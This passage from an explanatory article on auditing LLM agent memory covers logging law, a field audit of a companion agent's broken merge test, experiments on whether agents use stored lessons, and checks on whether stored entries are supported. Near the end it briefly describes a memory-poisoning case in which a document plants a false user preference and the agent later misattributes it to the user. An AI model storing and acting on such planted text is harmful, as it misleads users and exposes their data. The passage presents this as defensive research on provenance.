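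As with content recording, the customer has to arrange these records in advance. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours, but those copies may no longer exist when an auditor arrives months later. To limit the private data involved, Zhao suggests that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For injection, that could be a hash of each prompt, though the hash alone would not reveal what a missing prompt contained.

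None of this shows that an entry is true. Entry m57 was wrong about production, but the provider and the database would both have accurate records of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A customer cannot rely on the law to require these records. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping provision of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the ..." over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after release and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

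The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028. The current text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates.

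A coding agent like the one in the payments example would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could. The screening agent's developer would then have to build in logging, though the article does not specifically require the log to show which remembered facts about an applicant the model read. An employer who wants to check this later would have to ask for that record in the contract, along with a copy of the log that the developer cannot edit.

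## What did a full audit of one deployed memory find?

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Seiya Ikeda and Shin-nosuke Ishikawa of the Japanese consultancy Mamezo audit Lita, a companion agent they built themselves, so they did not need to ask another developer for logs. Lita wrote to its memory 839 times, but two of its three memory layers never merged any entries.

### Lita and its users

Lita ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used an open-weight Qwen3 model that the researchers hosted themselves. Lita had the persona of a child in the later years of primary school and could start conversations. Besides the last 20 turns of a conversation, it kept three layers of memory. Long-term memory held up to 100 facts per user. The user model held observations about each person's habits, up to three in each of four categories. The self-narrative held up to 50 first-person notes on what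 Lita had "noticed" about itself.

The second and third layers were supposed to turn repeated observations into settled ones. Each entry started with a confidence of 0.3. If a new observation matched an existing entry, the software would raise that entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing the observation. A contradiction would lower it by 0.15. The software counted an entry as settled at 0.7, which takes four matches. When a store was full, the software removed the lowest-confidence entry. It added the highest-confidence entries to the prompt, eight from the self-narrative and two from each category of the user model.

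Nine of the researchers' colleagues, all IT consultants, used Lita for about 32 days in March and April 2026 and then filled in an anonymous questionnaire. The logs also cover the first author's test account. To turn Lita's notes into claims that people could rate, the first author gave the self-narrative to Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted seven statements for him to revise. This step can change the claims being tested. One statement, that Lita feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone, appeared in no single note. The model had condensed it from 33 notes that each described one small change.

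For each claim, the auditors decided what evidence would settle it and where to look for it, then compared the users' ratings with the logs and the code. They used three verdicts like Zhao's. They gave a reason for every "unresolved" verdict, so a reader could tell whether nobody had checked the claim or the records were not enough to settle it.

### A merge test that could never succeed

To decide whether two entries matched, the software put both in lower case, split them at spaces and looked for at least three shared pieces. In Python, that amounts to:

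```python
def matches(new, old):
    shared = set(new.lower().split()) & set(old.lower().split())
    return len(shared) >= 3
```

Two invented English notes, "I love the sound of rain" and "I noticed the sound of boiling soup", match because they share "i", "the", "sound" and "of". Lita's notes were in Japanese, which does not separate words with spaces, as Microsoft's *Text boundaries* explains. Each note therefore counted as one long piece, and two notes could share at most one piece. Even an exact copy of a stored note would have failed the test. None of the 1,225 possible pairs of the 50 notes left at the end shared a piece.

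An auditor would have to try this function on text in the language the agent uses, because English notes would have passed the test.

Two other routines could not have run in any language, because no code called them. One would have condensed the self-narrative every week, and the other would have pruned entries with low confidence.

The logs fit this explanation. The software wrote 402 observations to the user model and 184 notes to the self-narrative. Every entry still had a confidence of 0.3, no entry's observation count rose above 1, and the software never flagged a contradiction. Because all the confidence values were equal, the rule for removing the least certain entry removed the oldest one. The eight notes included in each prompt were also the oldest remaining ones rather than the best established.

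By the end, the user model had discarded 296 of its 402 observations, or 73.6 percent. That figure needs the store's capacity beside it. With 12 places for each of ten accounts, the user model could never have kept more than 120 separate observations, so even a perfect version would have kept at most

120 / 402 = 29.9 percent

as separate entries. Lita kept 26.4 percent. A working merge test would have let repeated observations strengthen an entry instead of pushing another one out, and the confidence values would then have affected which entries survived.

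The cap also helps explain why the store kept the smallest share of observations about the most talkative participant. It kept 12 of 61 for that person, compared with 10 of 15 for the least talkative. Ikeda and Ishikawa attribute the pattern to the fixed capacity together with the broken confidence values, but a cap of 12 alone would have produced much of it.

Nothing in Lita's conversation revealed the fault. The first author had worked with the contents of the self-narrative twice in April while preparing the questionnaire, and the audit uncovered the problem four months later.

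### What the users thought and what the software did

The percentages below show where the average rating fell on its scale, so 50 percent is the midpoint.

| Claim | Users' rating | Evidence from the records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 long-term facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | No merges in the user model; 73.6% of observations discarded | Designed accumulation contradicted; understanding by other routes unresolved |
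| Lita changed through conversations with everyone | 1 of 9 agreed | No merges in the self-narrative; weekly consolidation never called | Designed consolidation contradicted; change by other routes unresolved |
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound in 18.2% of messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of participants' messages | Supported as a habit of speech |
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |

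The split verdicts in the second and third rows are the most instructive. The logs and code refute the claim that Lita accumulated observations as its designers intended, but not the claim that it understood someone's interests. The model still had access to the 106 surviving observations, the long-term facts and the recent conversation, any of which could have helped it respond well.

The verdict on recall covers only whether facts persisted in long-term memory and were recalled. The audit did not measure whether Lita had recorded them correctly. It also could not show how well the memory would choose between facts once full, because the memory held about 25 facts per account on average, with room for 100, and never lost one.

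Part of the difference in words about sound is due to length, because Lita's messages were about twice as long as the participants'.

### Which memory claims can users check?

Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check a claim when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or in themselves. Anyone who reads a month of messages can tell whether Lita keeps mentioning sounds, and participants are the best judges of whether Lita has understood them. Claims about memory are harder for users to check. They notice when the agent recalls last week's trip, and may notice when it forgets, but the user model can discard hundreds of observations without any effect they would notice.

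Other studies support the first part of this argument. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people rated robots' recall much higher when the robots had long-term memory. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used data from a wearable ring, participants also noticed the chatbot's memory, although one did not notice that it was using the ring data.

Broader user ratings are a poor guide to what a system's memory does. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots with and without personalisation over several sessions. Users rated all of them as increasingly competent, and memory made no significant difference to the ratings. *PAIR* (2026) studied a companion that infers emotions. Users rated its learning over time at an average of 5.37 out of 7, although the error in its estimates of how positive or negative they felt did not fall significantly across days. The companion may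 have learned something that this measure missed, but nine participants described corrections that did not last or said they had eventually stopped correcting it.

Users may also misjudge what to look for. Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought that a model's memory lasted for only one conversation. Someone who believes this would have no reason to ask whether last month's observations had survived.

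Ikeda and Ishikawa also claim that users who see an agent recall something assume the rest of its memory works too. The evidence for this is thin. The participants rated Lita's understanding of their interests lower than its recall, so they may have noticed that the user model worked less well. With nine participants, the 95 percent interval for the recall rating alone runs from 50.0 to 81.5 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they argue for this effect but did not measure it. They also offer other explanations for the low ratings of the relationship, including short contact, since seven of the nine usually talked to Lita for less than five minutes at a time.

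Participants also rarely saw Lita bring up something from long-term memory unprompted, the behaviour that most obviously suggests a good memory. The software generated 19,734 candidate thoughts that would have led Lita to do this, and it expressed 123 of them across ten accounts. Another model call screened every candidate, mainly for repetition.

Letting users inspect the store helps only partly. Lita's users could type a command to list what it remembered about them, but the list left out discarded entries. A user who saw 12 entries could not tell that the software had discarded another 49, or that none of the 12 had ever risen in confidence. *MemoSync* keeps more for the user by adding each audit verdict to the relevant entry's history.

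Reading an agent's output can still expose many other faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs, all of which went unnoticed for a time while the automated checks reported no problem. A person reading the output eventually caught about 70 percent of them. But Wu could include only failures that somebody had discovered, so a fault like Lita's could stay out of such a collection indefinitely.

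### Replaying the writes with a different test

There might have been zero merges because Lita never repeated itself. To check, the researchers replayed the 184 self-narrative writes in order, using GPT-4o's judgement instead of the broken test. They kept the cap of 50 notes and the confidence rules.

They tried two criteria. Under the strict one, two notes matched if they recorded the same specific realisation. Under the other, a new note was redundant if it added nothing to what one could say about Lita. For example, a note about a washing machine and one about soba broth record different realisations but might show the same disposition.

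| Test used in the replay | Merges | Notes removed | Notes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 1 (0.5%) | 133 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, redundant | 47 (25.5%) | 87 | 2 |

Under the redundancy criterion, the lowest confidence among the eight notes sent to the model would have risen from 0.3 to 0.5, and the prompt would have contained the best-established notes, as the design intended. The researchers suggest that future systems should compare what notes imply about the agent rather than the episodes they describe. The gap between 0.5 and 25.5 percent makes this worth testing, but nobody has run such an agent.

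#### Two people could not agree on what was redundant

The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements by labelling 100 pairs of notes themselves, without seeing its answers or each other's. One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists. They therefore agreed on 58 pairs, the nine that both called redundant and 49 that neither did. Two people who labelled at random with those frequencies would agree on

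0.36 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.76 ≈ 0.573

of the pairs. The statistic kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect:

κ = (0.58 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) ≈ 0.02.

For the strict criterion it was 0.08. Neither criterion therefore gave the researchers a stable human answer against which to mark the model.

The wording of the redundancy question also affected the results. Given three versions, GPT-4o merged 100, 6.7 and 40 percent of the 15 most similar pairs, and the researchers adopted the third. When they translated that version into English and asked GPT-4o about 398 pairs, it called 0.3 percent redundant, compared with 5.8 percent in Japanese.

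They then estimated how the judge's errors would change the result. When the standard was only the pairs they agreed on, the merge rate had a median of 37.5 percent, with an interval from 22.0 to 55.7 percent. When the standard was one person's labels, it was 52.2 or 63.0 percent, depending on the person. The replay is good evidence that Lita's notes contained some repetition, but it can't establish how much.

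#### Why the replay is not a repaired Lita

A replay uses the notes that the broken system wrote. If the merge test had worked from the start, different notes would have gained confidence and reached the prompt. The model would have read different text and might have written different notes the next day, so the replayed history might never have occurred. The replay also left out the user model, so it doesn't show how many observations about people a repair would have saved.

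A better test of a repair is to run the repaired software. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* with their own memory system. One component was supposed to learn from feedback which search settings worked best, but an identifier mismatch kept the feedback from reaching it. Using simulated users, they ran the production code through 120 searches with the fault and 120 without it. None of the component's estimates moved from their starting values in the run with the fault, whereas all 82 estimates in the run without it did. In a third run, without the fault but also without user feedback, no estimates moved. These runs show that the repair lets feedback through, but not that feedback from real users would improve the searches.

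### How far the findings extend

Lita's auditors also built it, so, as with MemPalace's developers, their unfavorable findings are more credible than their favorable ones. Their software also wrote the logs, so by Zhao's standard the logs alone can't rule out an omission. The finding that no merges took place still holds up fairly well because the source code independently explains it, but the finding that all 253 facts survived depends more on the logs.

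Because the questionnaire was anonymous, nobody can tell whether the participant who lost 49 of 61 observations was also the one who felt least understood. A future study could link ratings to logs, but participants would have to give up some anonymity, which they may be reluctant to do when the researchers are their colleagues.

An audit of one agent, used by nine colleagues in Japanese, can't show how common such faults are, but at least two other development teams have found similar ones in their own systems. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report that one code path in CUGA, an IBM assistant, never called the function that writes to memory. Their 50-task evaluation had found that memory had no significant effect. They later discovered that the store had never grown beyond its initial contents, so the evaluation had tested an agent that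 could not learn.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the component that chooses search settings in their system had made 5,657 choices without learning to prefer any setting. For each setting, it keeps two numbers, α and β, and estimates the setting's value as α / (α + β). A reward r between 0 and 1 adds r to α and 1 − r to β. In three stores, all 459 estimates were still exactly 0.5, their starting value. The count of choices kept rising, so anyone watching only that count would have thought the component was learning.

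The audit procedure can be used on such systems even though Lita's ratings can't be generalised to them. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers routinely report the number of writes and merges, the distribution of final confidence values and the share of entries retained. Each figure can mislead if it appears alone:

- A store that grows rules out the fault in CUGA, but Lita's stores also grew until they were full.
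- Confidence values that never move are a strong warning after hundreds of writes. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that perfectly balanced feedback would also leave their component's estimates at 0.5.
- A low merge count is ambiguous. Under the strict criterion, a working test would have merged one of Lita's notes, and its log would have looked almost the same as the broken one.
- Retention depends on the store's capacity, so a developer should report the two together.

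The quickest way to resolve an ambiguous merge count is to write the same observation twice, in the language the agent uses, and see whether the second copy merges. Wu similarly tests every new check by deliberately causing the problem it should catch. One such test raised no alarm, which led to the discovery of 67 existing checks that had run no code for months.

Even when confidence rises as designed, it measures how often a lesson is repeated. In Jayaram and colleagues' work, many episodes independently produced a lesson telling the agent to keep fetching pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed.

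These counts are still rare. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers almost never analyse patterns in memory operations, such as which entries the agent writes but never reads. It recommends logging every operation and reports that some teams get more from a "memory diff", a list of what changed in the store between two turns. A diff can expose private conversations, but a developer could give the counts to a customer because they contain no text from users.

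## Does the agent use what it has stored?

Counts of writes and merges show whether a store changes, but an agent could maintain its store perfectly and never act on it. Developers usually support a claim of use with a log entry showing a retrieval, a citation in the agent's answer, or a higher score with memory switched on. None of these establishes that the content of a stored entry caused an action.

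An agent that retrieves the memory "Payments uses MySQL in production" may still have taken the database's name from a configuration file, and the trace would look the same either way. If the agent cites the memory, the citation is only its own account of what it used.

A higher score can come from something added along with the memory. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its reasoning and memory in git, a version-control system. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the full system answered 47 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for a single call to the same model. But the system started every question with a fresh memory, so nothing from earlier questions could have helped. The researchers attribute the gain to making the model argue for each of the four answer options, and to a time limit of 600 seconds instead of 60.

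### Changing only the injected text

An auditor can test whether an entry matters with the same kind of comparison used for contradiction detection, but changing only the entry. The auditor keeps the task, model version, settings, files and the rest of the prompt the same across repeated runs, and restores the store before each run so that notes written in one don't affect the next. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test to choose entries, comparing the model's behaviour without a candidate entry, with it, and with an altered version.

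It matters where the auditor makes the change. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, found that 52.2 percent of their random changes to a store left the retrieved text exactly as it was. A test like that can find no effect simply because the model read the same text both times. They express the relationship as a product:

effect of storing the entry = P(retrieved) × effect of injecting it.

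If the search returns an entry for one request in ten, and the entry raises success by 20 points when the model reads it, deleting it from the store lowers average success by only 2 points. If the search never returns the entry, deleting it has no effect, however useful it would have been. Directly changing the injected text avoids this problem.

An auditor should check for retrieval failures first because they are common. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) reports that, on the LoCoMo benchmark, the agent failed more often at retrieving stored entries than at using the ones it retrieved. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent depending on the search method, but varied by only 3 to 8 points depending on how the system wrote its entries.

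### A constructed example

Two invented agents receive the same request for a refund script 100 times under each of five conditions. A script succeeds if it connects to MySQL, the correct database. The harness normally places the entry under the heading "Check these notes from earlier work before you act".

| Condition | What the model reads | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
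| Normal | Heading and "Payments uses MySQL in production" | 80% | 80% |
| Removed | Neither heading nor entry | 55% | 55% |
| Emptied | Heading only | 60% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Heading and "The invoice page has a blue header" | 58% | 79% |
| Corrupted | Heading and "Payments uses PostgreSQL in production" | 20% | 77% |

A developer who only switched memory on and off would report a gain of 25 points for both agents. The other conditions divide that gain into parts:

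normal − removed = (emptied − removed) + (irrelevant − emptied) + (normal − irrelevant).

The first difference on the right is the effect of the heading, the second is the effect of having any text under it, and the third is the effect of the entry's content. The sum is 5 − 2 + 22 = 25 for Agent A and 23 + 1 + 1 = 25 for Agent B. Agent A used the entry, while Agent B gained almost everything from the heading, perhaps because the word "check" prompted it to look at existing scripts.

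The corrupted condition tests whether the agent follows the particular value it reads. If Agent A's failed scripts connect to PostgreSQL, the entry determined the agent's choice of database. If they fail in other ways, the false entry may only have confused it.

With 100 runs per condition, Agent A's 22-point difference has a 95 percent margin of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 5-point difference has a margin of about 14 points and could easily be chance. Since every run repeats the same request, the results don't show how either agent treats other requests.

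### Raw records and condensed lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this kind of test to agents that improve by storing experience. It covers four agent designs and nine environments, including science questions, web browsing and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The abstract gives the number of models as 13. The set-up section gives it as ten but lists 13.

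The researchers distinguish raw experience, the step-by-step record of an earlier task, from condensed experience, a summary or lesson drawn from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the condensed experience, corrupted parts of it, or replaced it with irrelevant statements or filler symbols such as "%$#&". They also removed each kind of experience altogether.

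Agents depended heavily on the raw records. G-Memory, a design that gives several cooperating agents a shared memory, succeeded on 78.4 percent of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the model Qwen3-235B-A22B. Replacing its reference records with unrelated ones lowered success to 47.8 percent. Replacing its condensed lessons with filler lowered success to 77.6 percent, which is one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records the agents had collected themselves lowered success from 75.4 to 47.0 percent.

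The raw records might have overshadowed the lessons, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, a design that supplies only condensed lessons. They used four groups of tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler, made little difference and sometimes slightly raised success, as with Agent B. The researchers suggest that the gain may come from the presence or style of a block of text. Altering the lessons also made little difference with three other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

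One of the three causes they propose is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the task. To study this, they examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 62 to 79 percent of these failures, depending on the website. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less often distracted (19 to 45 percent) and more often relied on wrong assumptions or jumped to conclusions.

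Another proposed cause is that the model gives lessons little weight. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each piece of text. Lessons contributed little, raw records contributed more, and the record of the current task dominated the model's later layers. But the researchers calculated this from the prompt just before the agent's final action, so the estimate could miss the influence of a lesson that shaped the plan at the first step.

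The third cause is that some tasks don't need stored experience. On 100 questions that each required several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 percent correctly with its experience intact and 63 to 65 percent with each alteration, including those to the raw records.

### What unchanged success rates leave open

The evidence for the first cause is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore condensed lessons, because a lesson can only mislead an agent that uses it. In one published case, a user asks how large a refund to expect on a cancelled order. The agent with lessons cites stored advice not to open an order's details if the total is visible, and it gives the visible total. It fails, while the agent without lessons opens the details and succeeds. This is only one pair of runs, and the agent itself supplied the explanation. But if lessons help on about as many tasks as they harm, average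 success will hardly change even though the lessons strongly affect behaviour.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measure these effects separately. Gain is the rate at which the agent with memory succeeds on tasks it fails without memory, and Regression is the rate at which it fails on tasks it solves without memory. They also reran the agent without memory and found a Regression of 9.7 percent from ordinary variation between runs alone. The self-evolvers study reports no such baseline, so some of the failures it attributes to lessons may be due to chance.

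Chance also affects the ReasoningBank result. One of the four groups has 106 tasks. At success rates near 50 percent, the difference between two independent conditions of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a moderate effect could go undetected. Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces the margin, and the repetition across models makes a large effect unlikely. But the paper's account of its experiments mentions neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals.

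The "corrupted" lessons are also a weaker test than their name suggests. In the published example, tags such as "CORRUPTED_842" replace a few words, but most of the advice remains readable, so an agent that followed it would have little reason to act differently. The irrelevant and filler conditions provide better evidence because they leave no advice to follow.

Success rates can also miss real changes in behaviour. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied files of project instructions for coding agents. Unlike learned memory, these files load with every task, but they raise the same question of whether the agent uses what it is given. The instructions did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but agents that had them ran more tests and searched more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task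 when the instructions mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv also need it.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar pattern in one project whose context file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, though this comparison covers only a handful of tasks. Pass rates barely differed across the whole experiment, but agents always passed or always failed most of the tasks, and those tasks could not show an effect from changing memory. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 120 to 200 tasks. With 17 tasks, even ten repeats of each would detect a 15-point difference only 58 percent of the time.

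An agent may also be right to ignore bad advice. If it reads "Payments uses PostgreSQL", finds MySQL in the configuration and writes a MySQL script, its success rate will not fall, and calling it unfaithful to its memory would penalise good judgement. But good judgement can't fully explain the ReasoningBank result. If agents followed good lessons and rejected bad ones, replacing the good ones with filler should have lowered success. It mostly didn't, so the original lessons were probably unhelpful, unnecessary or unused, or their good and bad effects cancelled out.

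An auditor can distinguish these readings with a few extra measurements.

| Possible reading | Measurement to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Content changes actions but not success | Tool calls, files opened and values chosen | Actions differ between normal and filler conditions |
| Good and bad effects cancel out | Gain and Regression, compared with reruns without memory | Both are higher than in the reruns |
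| The agent rejects bad advice | True and false versions of the same entry, with a count of the agent's checks | The agent follows the true version, and checks and rejects the false one |
| The task doesn't need memory | Matched tasks in which only the entry holds the answer | Content matters in these tasks but not in the original ones |
| The agent ignores the content | The same matched tasks | Success stays at the level without memory |

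An arbitrary value works well for the matched tasks. The auditor might store "Refund scripts must carry the label PX-71", make sure the label appears nowhere else, and ask for a refund script. In other runs, the auditor changes the label in the entry to QD-48. If the label in the script changes with the entry, the agent used the entry's content.

### Does memory of old problems help with new ones?

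Shekar and colleagues tested whether lessons from solved problems make a model more accurate on new problems. They recorded their hypotheses before the experiments. They compared a model with no memory to one with the same lessons stored in a text file, a vector database, a graph or a git repository.

A small first test shows why the larger ones were necessary. On 40 science questions, the agent with git memory scored 15 points higher than the agent without memory, with a 95 percent interval from −2.5 to +32.5. In a planned repeat with 98 questions, the difference was 1.0 point. The rankings also changed, with the text file moving from worst to best and the vector database from second-best to worst.

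The largest test used 500 mathematics problems, with 2,000 other solved problems available as memory. The model scored 66.6 percent without memory and between 65.8 and 68.2 percent with different kinds of memory. The best kind scored 1.6 points higher than no memory, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.6, so a large benefit is unlikely but a gain of 3 or 4 points is possible. Generating five answers without memory and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

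The experiment then varied how closely an injected worked example resembled the new problem. Most comparisons used 200 hard problems, while the one with examples that needed the same method but had different numbers used 196.

| Injected example | Change with a 7-billion-parameter model | Change with a 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The identical problem | +12.0 points | +28.5 points |
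| A paraphrase of it | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the gains in the first two rows are statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers fixed the decision rule for the same-method test on the larger model before running it. They conclude that the models copied answers and did not learn methods, and that memory helps only above a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That threshold is approximate, because the same-method examples averaged 0.72 and the paraphrases 0.95. The paraphrases also usually contained an answer that the model could copy, so similarity is not the only difference between those rows. Even with the identical problem and its solution in the prompt, the smaller model answered only 65 percent correctly, so retrieving the right memory did not guarantee that the model used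 it.

The null result covers short lessons and worked examples for mathematics and science questions, with open-weight models of 7, 9 and 32 billion parameters. Shekar and colleagues exclude frontier models, full records of earlier reasoning and groups of agents from their conclusion. They also set aside a test in a simulated science environment, where the agent scored about 12 percent with or without memory, too low for a fair comparison. The result is also weak evidence about stored facts, because even a model that can solve a new algebra problem without notes can't work out which database a company uses.

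Lee and colleagues found a benefit from condensed lessons in interactive tasks, where a lesson can contain details of the environment, such as the format of a command. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, lessons alone raised the average score across eight sets of tasks from 79.5 to 87.0, and adding access to the original records raised it to 90.2. Three older memory methods, including ReasoningBank, averaged only 80.3 to 81.7 on the same tasks, so the design of the memory makes a large difference. However, the gain from lessons alone was measured by comparing normal memory with removed memory. Without a filler condition, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the content of the lessons.

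The team's analysis of 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory gives more direct evidence that agents follow lessons. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 52 percent of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. This contradicts the idea that agents simply ignore condensed lessons, but the causes were judged by a model and not tested by intervention.

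*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the self-evolvers study, tests a different way of supplying experience, providing it only when the agent requests it. Blanking out the requested experience lowered success in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two memory designs and three benchmarks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and ReasoningBank, for example, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.8 to 86.6 percent. Some of the other drops were below 2 points, and the study included no condition with irrelevant text.

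When GPT-5.2 could choose whether to consult ReasoningBank, it made an average of 0.00 requests per task on all three benchmarks. In this case a retrieval log is nearly enough to answer the question, because lessons the model never received can't have influenced it.

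## Is what is stored supported, current and true?

An agent that follows its memory also follows the mistakes in it. *Memory Is a Derivation*, a paper from New York University, tested three models with either a correct memory entry or a distorted one, keeping everything else the same. On questions the distortion affected, the distorted entry raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points.

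An auditor has to check the content of each entry against three things: the evidence available when the agent wrote it, to see whether it is supported; the latest record, to see whether it is current; and the world, to see whether it is true.

### Support when the entry is written

DerivAudit, the audit method in *Memory Is a Derivation*, first checks whether the evidence for an entry lies outside the passages that the writer cited. Labellers judge each entry twice, once with only the cited passages and once with up to 12 more that a keyword search finds earlier in the history, to a maximum of 16 in total. The passages appear in date order, with no sign of which ones the writer cited. Later messages don't count as evidence, and neither do older memory entries, because these may derive from the same conversation.

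The next step is to check the entry's full meaning. The researchers split each entry into "obligations", the separate claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold:

an entry is supported if and only if every one of its obligations is supported.

To support the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the history has to show the move, the job, and that the job caused the move. For each of these, labellers answer separately whether some set of passages establishes it and whether some set refutes it, so they can't mistake missing evidence for evidence against it. A later change doesn't refute an entry, because whether the entry is still current is a separate question from whether the history supports it.

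The researchers applied this to 400 unedited memory writes, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from the shorter HaluMem dataset. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 percent of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0 percent of the HaluMem ones. About 60 percent of these had the missing support elsewhere in the history, which left 17 to 21 percent of all entries unsupported. Checking only the citations would therefore have more than doubled the number of entries reported as unsupported.

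In one unsupported entry, a user called Sharon Brown "is actively building" a sports academy with the help of a supportive social network. According to the conversation, she hoped to found an academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The writer recorded a hope as an activity and added an unsupported link between the two facts.

DerivAudit's last step tests how a checking model would handle such entries before they are stored. Of the 391 entries with clear labels, 313 had support and 78 did not. The table shows the results for each model when it had the wider history and checked the obligations. The last column is calculated from these counts.

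| Checking model | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries kept | Unsupported share of the resulting store |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.9% | 90.7% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0% | 93.9% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 97.4% | 18% |

A developer's claim that a model verifies every entry before storage could be true even if the store is only a few points better than one with no check.

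Plausible fragments seem to mislead the checkers. The researchers built entries that joined true facts through a relation the history never stated. Qwen accepted 88 percent of these entries when the evidence contained the facts, and 10 percent when irrelevant text of the same length replaced the facts. Asking for more checks can also make a checker reject supported entries. When Gemma had to verify four additional details that the researchers knew to be true, the share of supported entries it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent.

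Models also produced most of the reference labels. Two model instances labelled each entry, and a third settled their disagreements. People reviewed a sample and agreed with 96.0 percent of the labels in it. The keyword search can also miss evidence, so the researchers leave an entry unresolved if the search reaches its limit without finding support.

An entry that passes a support check can lose its support later. The researchers followed entries through four rounds of rewriting and counted those whose timing had changed. The share rose from 8.4 to 69.7 percent with Gemma and from 7.0 to 91.1 percent with Qwen. Other conditions varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Even so, an auditor should check support again after consolidation.

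### Repeated summaries that seem to corroborate each other

A stored sentence alone doesn't show whether it came from a user's request, a web page or a model's guess. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a document containing a planted statement that its user prefers to make data public. Consolidation turns the statement into an entry in the user's profile, and the agent later tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

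He and Yu propose typed provenance, in which every entry carries a role and links to its sources. Observed events and reports from an authenticated person count as grounded. Calculations, interpretations and recorded beliefs count as derived and keep their dependencies. The model's background knowledge, unchecked search results and hypotheses count as unverified. No entry that depends on unverified material may become grounded. The engineer's message about PostgreSQL would be an attributed report, which establishes what the engineer said but not which database the service used.

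The links also expose false agreement. Suppose the payments agent's store contains the engineer's message, a weekly summary and a project overview, and all of them mention PostgreSQL. A search returns three matching records, but both summaries derive from the message. He and Yu trace each record back to its roots, the original sources that the policy accepts, and define

u and v are independent if and only if Roots(u) and Roots(v) are both non-empty and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅.

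All three records have the same single root, so they count as one piece of evidence, however many more summaries the agent writes.

An agent can also corroborate its own false entry through conversation. It retrieves the entry and mentions it to the user, who doesn't object, and extraction then saves the remark as a new fact. If the software also records the assistant's remark as an acceptable original source, the new entry will look independent of the old one. In HaluMem, Chen and colleagues inserted false assistant statements that the user never confirmed. On the shorter dataset, the five systems that exposed their entries stored between 19 and 55 percent of these statements.

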